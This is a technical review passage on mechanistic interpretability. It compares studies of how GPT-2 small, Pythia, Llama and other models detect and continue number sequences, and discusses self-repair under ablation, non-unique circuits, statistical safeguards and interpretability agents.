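These differences help explain why studies report different heads. Teplica found six heads in Distil-GPT2 using replacements that change the value but keep the order. Replacements with random numbers, which made head 2.4 look important, change both. Lan and colleagues also changed both in GPT-2 small, so their circuits should contain detectors as well as components that carry the value.

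The likely counterparts in the two models fit this explanation. Head 9.1's counterpart, 4.1, is one of Teplica's six, while head 4.4's counterpart, 2.4, matters only with random replacements. Lan and colleagues report that the most important components stayed the same when they used repeated or permuted items instead of random ones. But a random permutation of four items moves the last one three times out of four, so permuting the items doesn't isolate order either.

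Other studies used replacements that hide the components that detect sequences. Xu averaged over ordered sequences, so removing OLMoE's previous-token heads more likely hurt performance by removing information about particular items than by removing the signal that they were in order. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small*, replacements such as "If today is house, tomorrow is" keep the cue to increment, so they can't reveal which components respond to it.

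### Detecting items and detecting order

Researchers have found candidate detectors in four models. The percentages in the last column are the share of the logit difference lost when the head is removed, across numerals, number words and months.

| Model | Component | What it responds to | Do the items have to be in order? | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil-GPT2 | Head 2.4 | The number one below the current one | No, but the lower number must come earlier | Important with random replacements, almost no effect with consecutive ones |
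| GPT-2 small | Head 1.5 | Earlier items of the same type | No | 13–38% in the full model |
| GPT-2 small | Head 4.4 | Earlier items of the same type | Yes | 13–54% in the full model |
| Llama-2-7B | Head 5.25 | Earlier items of the same type | Yes | 13–29% in the pruned circuits |
| Pythia-70M | Layer 1 features | Several numbers | No | Estimated effect on a succession feature |
| Pythia-70M | Layer 2 features | Increasing numbers | Yes | Estimated effect on a succession feature |

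This table shows two different abilities. Head 1.5 and the layer 1 features don't depend on order, so they could signal that another number is likely but not which one. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, they are in earlier layers than the components that need the right order. This fits the two-step detection that Mueller's circuit suggests.

Head 2.4 falls somewhere in between. It can attend only to earlier text, so it finds a predecessor for every number after the first in a rising run, and for none in a falling run such as " 150 149 148 147". If a rising run is shuffled, each number's predecessor comes before it half the time. A later component could therefore detect rising order by averaging how often head 2.4 finds a match. This is consistent with the observed attention patterns, but Teplica did not look for such a component.

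Detection also has different meanings across the studies. Lan and colleagues define one of the model's two sub-tasks as identifying the sequence members, which includes telling numbers from words in their sentences. They also suggest that head 7.11 may detect when the next number is due, since a number follows each "born in". A model could do both without checking whether the numbers go up by one.

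The evidence for order detectors in Pythia-70M comes from only one of its two circuits, Mueller's later one, which contains features labelled as detecting increasing numbers. In the circuit for the correct answer, Marks and colleagues describe early features for particular numbers, such as "3", followed by broader ones that also cover "iii" and "Three".

Overall, the table supports the claim that different components detect a sequence and produce its next item. The test in *Successor Heads* also supports this claim. It applies a head's OV map to single tokens, and the head still promotes the next item even though there is no sequence to detect. The main weakness in the evidence is that most of the table describes where heads attend or when features are active, which doesn't show that their outputs carry order without also carrying value.

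### The case against separation

The strongest evidence against independent circuits is that Lan and colleagues traced connections in GPT-2 small from the detectors, heads 4.4 and 7.11, to the successor head, 9.1. If head 9.1 depends on those signals to attend to the latest item, the model doesn't compute the successor independently and combine it with the result of detection later. The effect of " tomorrow" on head 9.1's attention suggests that days of the week are handled similarly.

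The same connections may also carry the number's value. A head that attends from " 150" to " 149" can copy information about 149 as well as indicate that a predecessor is present. Later layers could use this information both to recognise the sequence and to work out the next number, so ablating the head would impair both. That would undermine even the modest claim that different components do the two jobs.

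Induction, the copying behaviour that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses to define induction heads, could also help with both detecting a sequence and producing its next item. In "Step 1 ... Step 2 ... Step", finding the earlier uses of "Step" retrieves the numbers that followed them and also shows that the text is a list. But in a bare run of consecutive numbers, no token repeats, so literal induction can't help.

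Detection and production may not be separate when a model has memorised the sequence. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models run different kinds of mechanism in parallel, from simple word statistics to compact general rules. A model that has seen "1 2 3 4" thousands of times could recognise the string and produce the "4" in a single lookup, but might need separate detection and incrementing for " 147 148 149". Lan and colleagues used only numbers up to 12, so their results could reflect a mixture of memorised lookup and separate detection and incrementing.

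None of these studies shows that detecting a sequence and producing its next item can each fail without the other. The researchers usually measured only how well the model predicted the next item, and that score falls if either ability fails. A better experiment would remove head 4.4 and then ask GPT-2 small for the day after Monday. If the model still answered "Tuesday" but could no longer continue "1 2 3", the loss would be specific to sequences.

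Llama-2-7B provides limited and mixed evidence. Lan and colleagues found that the model still correctly answered questions about which month it will be some months from now after they removed any one of heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. This suggests that the model has other ways to do what each head does. But removing either the successor head, 20.17, or head 16.0 alone stopped the model from continuing the Spanish sequence "uno dos tres". They don't list the detector head, 5.25, as having this effect. However, this is a single prompt, and the model failed to continue "seis siete ocho" only after they removed much larger sets of heads.

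### Recognising a task and carrying it out

Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, has tested a similar distinction more directly. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) gave models eight labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. Task recognition means identifying the possible labels, and task learning means selecting the one that fits the unlabelled example.

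Each head was scored by what it writes. A recognition head writes mostly in the directions of the labels' output vectors, and a learning head raises the correct label relative to the others. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama3-8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

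This shows that recognition can survive when learning fails, but not the reverse. A correct answer is always a valid label, so accuracy can't be higher than the share of valid labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of valid labels} \times \text{accuracy among valid labels}$$

The second factor, accuracy among valid labels, would show whether the model can still choose the right label without its recognition heads. If 20% of answers were valid labels and overall accuracy were 16% (an invented figure), the model would be right in 80% of the cases where it gave a label, so it would still be learning which label to choose. If overall accuracy were 8%, it would be right in 40% of those cases, about the level of random guessing across the datasets.

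Yang and colleagues found further evidence by scrambling the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made little difference to performance, but removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced it. They also found that induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, so induction may contribute more to recognition than to learning.

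The comparison with counting has limits. Knowing the possible labels is more like knowing that the answer is a number than noticing that the numbers are in order. The recognition heads also tend to be in later layers than the learning heads, whereas the candidate sequence detectors are in much earlier layers than the successor heads. The study therefore adds a useful way to measure the two jobs, but no direct evidence about order detection.

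A second study examines how models add one. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". With enough examples, models learn to answer 7. In Gemma-2 9B, some heads seem to detect, at each example's answer, that it differs from the expected one. Later heads attend to those answers from the final "=" and add one to the result.

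Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with the outputs the same heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model can therefore lose the extra step and still add perfectly, a selective failure of a kind the counting studies do not show. However, the ability that survived was addition rather than pattern detection.

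Adding the heads' outputs to a prompt like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3, also raised the score of 4. The heads had different effects. For example, head 39.7 promoted the next number and head 24.9 suppressed the current one. This experiment is close to the transplant needed to study counting. But if the outputs came from a sum whose answer was also 4, they could contain the number 4 itself rather than a general instruction to add one, so the donor prompt should have a different answer.

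*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes the closest parallel to a sequence detector. It studies three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". Heads in early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Their signal reaches the last position, where it makes about ninety later heads attend less to the start of the text. Those heads can then attend to the relevant labels and copy them. Without the signal, they attend mostly to the start and favour no label.

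An order detector could control head 9.1 much as " tomorrow" does, by changing where the head attends without changing what its OV map does. Detection and production would then use different components but not independent circuits. Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch, which developed this kind of control only when retrieving a label was penalised. Training on ordinary text would similarly penalise a head that increments every number.

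### A transplant experiment

To decide between the three claims, a researcher could extract a signal of order from one set of prompts and add it to others. For each latest number $n$, the model would run on an ordered list and an unordered list that both end in $n$. With $o_D$ for the output of the candidate detectors at the last position and $N$ for the set of latest numbers, the signal is

$$g = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{n \in N} \left[ o_D(\text{ordered}, n) - o_D(\text{unordered}, n) \right]$$

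Averaging over many numbers matters because the output of head 4.4 on " 325 326 327 328" may contain information about 327 or 328. The average should keep what the ordered lists have in common and remove most of the information about particular values. The experiment would then have four parts:

| Change | Result that supports separation | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add $g$ to an unordered list ending in 150 | " 151" gains on all other numbers | Different components |
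| Subtract $g$ from ordered runs and from "tomorrow" prompts | The runs fail but the next-day answers survive | Each job can fail alone |
| Disable the incrementing components | The model can't increment but still favours different numbers after ordered and unordered lists | Each job can fail alone |
| Copy the incrementing components' output from an unordered list ending in 150 into an ordered run ending in 150 | No change | Independent circuits |

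The first result would also need evidence that the incrementing components carry the value. If they do, copying their output from a run on a sequence ending in 328 into a run on one ending in 150 should make the model more likely to predict " 329".

If detection controls the successor head, the last change should damage the prediction, because the head would have written little or nothing useful when the model processed the unordered list. This result is more likely in GPT-2 small, given the connections that Lan and colleagues found. In that model, the incrementing components would have to include MLP 9, since the model continues numerals almost as well without head 9.1. Disabling MLP 9 might damage much more than incrementing, so the third test is the hardest to interpret.

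Gao and Gao use methods that would provide good controls. They add a signal only at its normal strength and compare it with random directions of the same size. They choose heads on one set of prompts and confirm the results on another. They also hold a later component at its original output while changing an earlier one. If adding $g$ to an unordered list raised the model's score for " 151" normally but not while head 9.1 and MLP 9 were held fixed, the order signal would have to work through those two components, which produce the next number.

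## How far ablation results can be trusted

Like every ablation, a transplant experiment would still depend on the assumption that the change in the prediction reflects what the altered component normally does. That assumption fails when later layers compensate for the change.

### When later layers compensate

The backup heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small are the best-known case of this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that it also happens on ordinary text and in several model families. They ablated heads one at a time and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

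$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This happened for many heads in later layers, on the tokens where those heads mattered most. Even for a single head, the compensation ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to overcorrection on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

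Removing more of the model can trigger strong compensation too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later components restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less.

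Ablation can understate a head's effect even when no backup component takes over. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where attention head 10.7 lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict if the token has already appeared in the text. This explained 39% of the self-repair, or compensation for ablated components, in a narrow task. It could also affect counting experiments, because the latest number is always in the text and its successor usually isn't. If the latest number is " 149", ablating a head that copies it would leave head 10.7 with less to suppress, so the copying head would look less influential than it is.

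Layer normalisation can compensate without any component changing its behaviour. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Logit differences should be affected less, because they are usually smaller than the logits themselves. With a difference of 5.0 between " 150" and " 149", the same rescaling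 adds only 0.10.

Zero ablation can distort the normalisation factor most. Zeroing the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even when the head was directly promoting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. The arithmetic tests in Llama-2-7B used zero ablation, which is another reason to treat their results with caution.

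Like Teplica, Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training leads to backup heads. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model whose developers had used no dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but it shows only that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout could still increase it. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in dropout.

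Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative explanation, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream. If one head doesn't make its usual contribution, a later head with the same ability makes it instead. They also note that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this explanation. If the same is true of heads that detect a number's predecessor, ablation may understate the importance of successor heads more than that of sequence detectors.

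Self-repair makes it harder to measure how much each part of a circuit contributes, but it is less of a problem for finding the circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads usually matter far more than the others, so they still stand out when self-repair hides a large share of their effect. They add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts. Counting prompts are very narrow, so such repair may be why removing head 9.1 reduces GPT-2 small's performance on numerals so little.

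### The same circuit, different scores

Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores for circuits were not robust to changes in the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) shows how large the differences can be. The researchers used the ACDC search to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated list of unrelated words, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three independent samples of each.

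A researcher can test an ACDC circuit by keeping only the connections ACDC selected, or by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping only a core of connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised this by 85 percentage points.

Many scores in the counting literature are for whole attention heads. These scores are reasonable evidence that a set of heads is enough to do the task, but much weaker evidence for a diagram of how information passes between those heads.

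The replacement matters just as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC had selected in only one frequency band, added them to the common core, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band, in percentage points:

| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 40.1 | 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 36.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

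The search used resampling, so it didn't test whether the circuits would work with other replacements. Under zero ablation, the larger models were close to chance with or without the extra connections, so a gain of 0.1 points doesn't show that the connections are useless.

Even the ranking of search methods depends on the study. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did very well on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. But in the four larger Pythia models, the circuits it found were right on only 2–15% of the copying prompts, while ACDC circuits of the same size were right on 88–96%. This is probably because attribution patching scores each connection separately, so the top-ranked connections may not form a working path.

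The choice of metric can also hide damage, as it did in Xu's greater-than test of OLMo. A percentage for a counting circuit is therefore hard to compare with one from another paper unless both used the same replacement data, metric and unit of removal.

### Different circuits for one behaviour

Two searches on the same model can return different circuits. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team found several error-free circuits, several valid interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that fitted one network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

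The copying experiment suggests that this problem also occurs outside toy networks. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search in Pythia-1.4B on new samples from the same frequency band, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on test prompts from another sample as on those from their own.

ACDC also selected different circuits for rare and common words, but this is weak evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms. The connections it selected for only one frequency band helped 81–97% as much on the other bands as on their own. The researchers conclude that the search picks from a pool of interchangeable circuits. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers in which two rules relied on different components.

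However, the circuits were not arbitrary. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as the full circuits, and the heads known to copy were concentrated in the part common to all five. This supports Lan and colleagues' decision to focus on the heads that appeared in most of their sequence circuits.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to a unique answer by looking for the smallest sufficient set of heads. The study compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. The researchers used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and therefore in the right answer. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last position from one prompt's run into the other's and checked whether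 the model switched to the other name. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this worked on more than 90% of pairs.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
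| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

These sets are much smaller than the 26-head IOI circuit because the rest of the model keeps running normally, so the heads only have to carry the information needed to choose between the names.

Each model has only one smallest sufficient set of heads. He et al. tested all 10,296 pairs of heads and found exactly one sufficient pair in each of the five seed models. GPT-2 small has no sufficient pair, and only one set of three among its 14 most influential heads is sufficient.

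The sets of heads differ between models. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers mean little, but the layers are more informative. All five seed models use one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, which looks like a common arrangement, while GPT-2 small uses layers 7 and 8. That difference may not be due to chance, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data with a different recipe.

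The size of the smallest set also depends on the 90% cutoff. With a cutoff of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads and the seed models need two or three. At that cutoff, the number of heads one seed model needed rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while its accuracy on the task hardly changed.

Larger models differ too. He and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads for recalling capital cities has two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three models answer almost perfectly.

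None of the counting studies includes such an exhaustive search. It would be feasible in Distil-GPT2, which has only 59,640 sets of three heads, and would show whether Teplica's six heads are one of many possible answers.

### Statistical safeguards

A search that tests many sets and keeps the best partly selects for luck. He and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false claim. They set the cutoff half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set truly met it. At least one set still appeared to pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

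The simplest protection is to test the chosen circuit on new prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues split each sample of 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for choosing the pruning threshold and 225 for the final test.

He and colleagues also developed a test that keeps running new interventions until the evidence is strong enough, while limiting the chance of a false claim to 5%. The number of interventions it needs depends on how far the true success rate $p$ is above the cutoff $\tau$. With an error limit of $\alpha$, the expected number is at least

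$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p \ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}}$$

For a 90% cutoff, this is about 70 interventions when the true rate is 97.5%, but about 21,000 when it is 90.5%. The actual tests took a median of 391 interventions for the best pair in seed 81 and 93,916 for the three heads in GPT-2 small.

Circuits from greedy pruning tend to need many prompts to test, because their scores end up just above the cutoff. For example, a new set of prompts could easily put one of the three sequence circuits in GPT-2 small below the 80% cutoff, although the formula doesn't apply to them directly because their scores are logit differences instead of success rates. The prompts also repeat the same few runs of items, so a confidence interval that treats every prompt as independent would be too narrow. A researcher should resample whole runs instead of single prompts.

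Repeating the search shows which parts of a circuit are stable. In the copying experiment, keeping only the connections that at least two of the three searches selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Three is a small number of repeats, but the full set of searches already took about 736 hours of GPU time.

A formal test of a circuit also needs something to compare it with. Each circuit in the copying experiment beat 100 random sets of the same number of connections, which gives $p = 1/101$, or about 0.01, by the formula Huang uses for heads. But random connections are easy to beat because they rarely form a complete path through the network. Matched random heads are a harder test. Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

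Comparisons between models can also be unreliable. Across all five Pythia models, the size of a circuit had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its connections common to every condition, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The higher correlation came entirely from differences between models, so a pattern across GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama could be equally misleading.

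### AI agents as circuit analysts

Many of these checks are repetitive, so it makes sense to automate them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a known circuit and works out what each component does. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and revised its explanation.

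The researchers tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, including IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small. Another language model judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that produced its explanation in one step from a fixed set of experimental results. If designing its own experiments didn't improve the agent's answers, a good score is poor evidence that it was doing good research.

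The agent may also have known some of the answers already. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. The same problem would affect a test on head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, because its role as a successor head has been in the literature since 2023.

Retrained models can help avoid this problem. The five seed models have the same architecture as GPT-2 small, but their successor heads, if they have any, could be anywhere in the model. An agent that found these heads and correctly predicted the effects of new ablations could not have recalled the answer from a paper.

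Published explanations are not always a reliable standard either. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They propose judging explanations by whether components with the same described role can replace one another in the model, which doesn't require a human-written explanation for comparison.

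### Complete explanations and nearer goals

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer aim mainly to explain neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team, the first to change, moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems where progress can help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful sooner.

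*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues instead that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including work on sparse models. AI tools may also make the work much easier. In 2023, Nick Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, now at Goodfire and using newer AI tools, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

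Anthropic's decision is a judgement about where research effort will be most useful, and it isn't evidence against any particular circuit. But it weakens one argument for studying counting, that small circuits will eventually add up to a full account of a large model. After three years of work on number sequences in GPT-2 small, researchers still disagree about what MLP 9 does.

Small circuits remain useful for testing methods. A monitor that reads a model's internal activations faces some of the same problems as a probe or an ablation, and those problems are easier to find in a model with 72 heads. Less proof is also needed, because a researcher can show that GPT-2 small uses certain heads to continue "1 2 3" without explaining the rest of the network. Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would require something much closer to a complete account.
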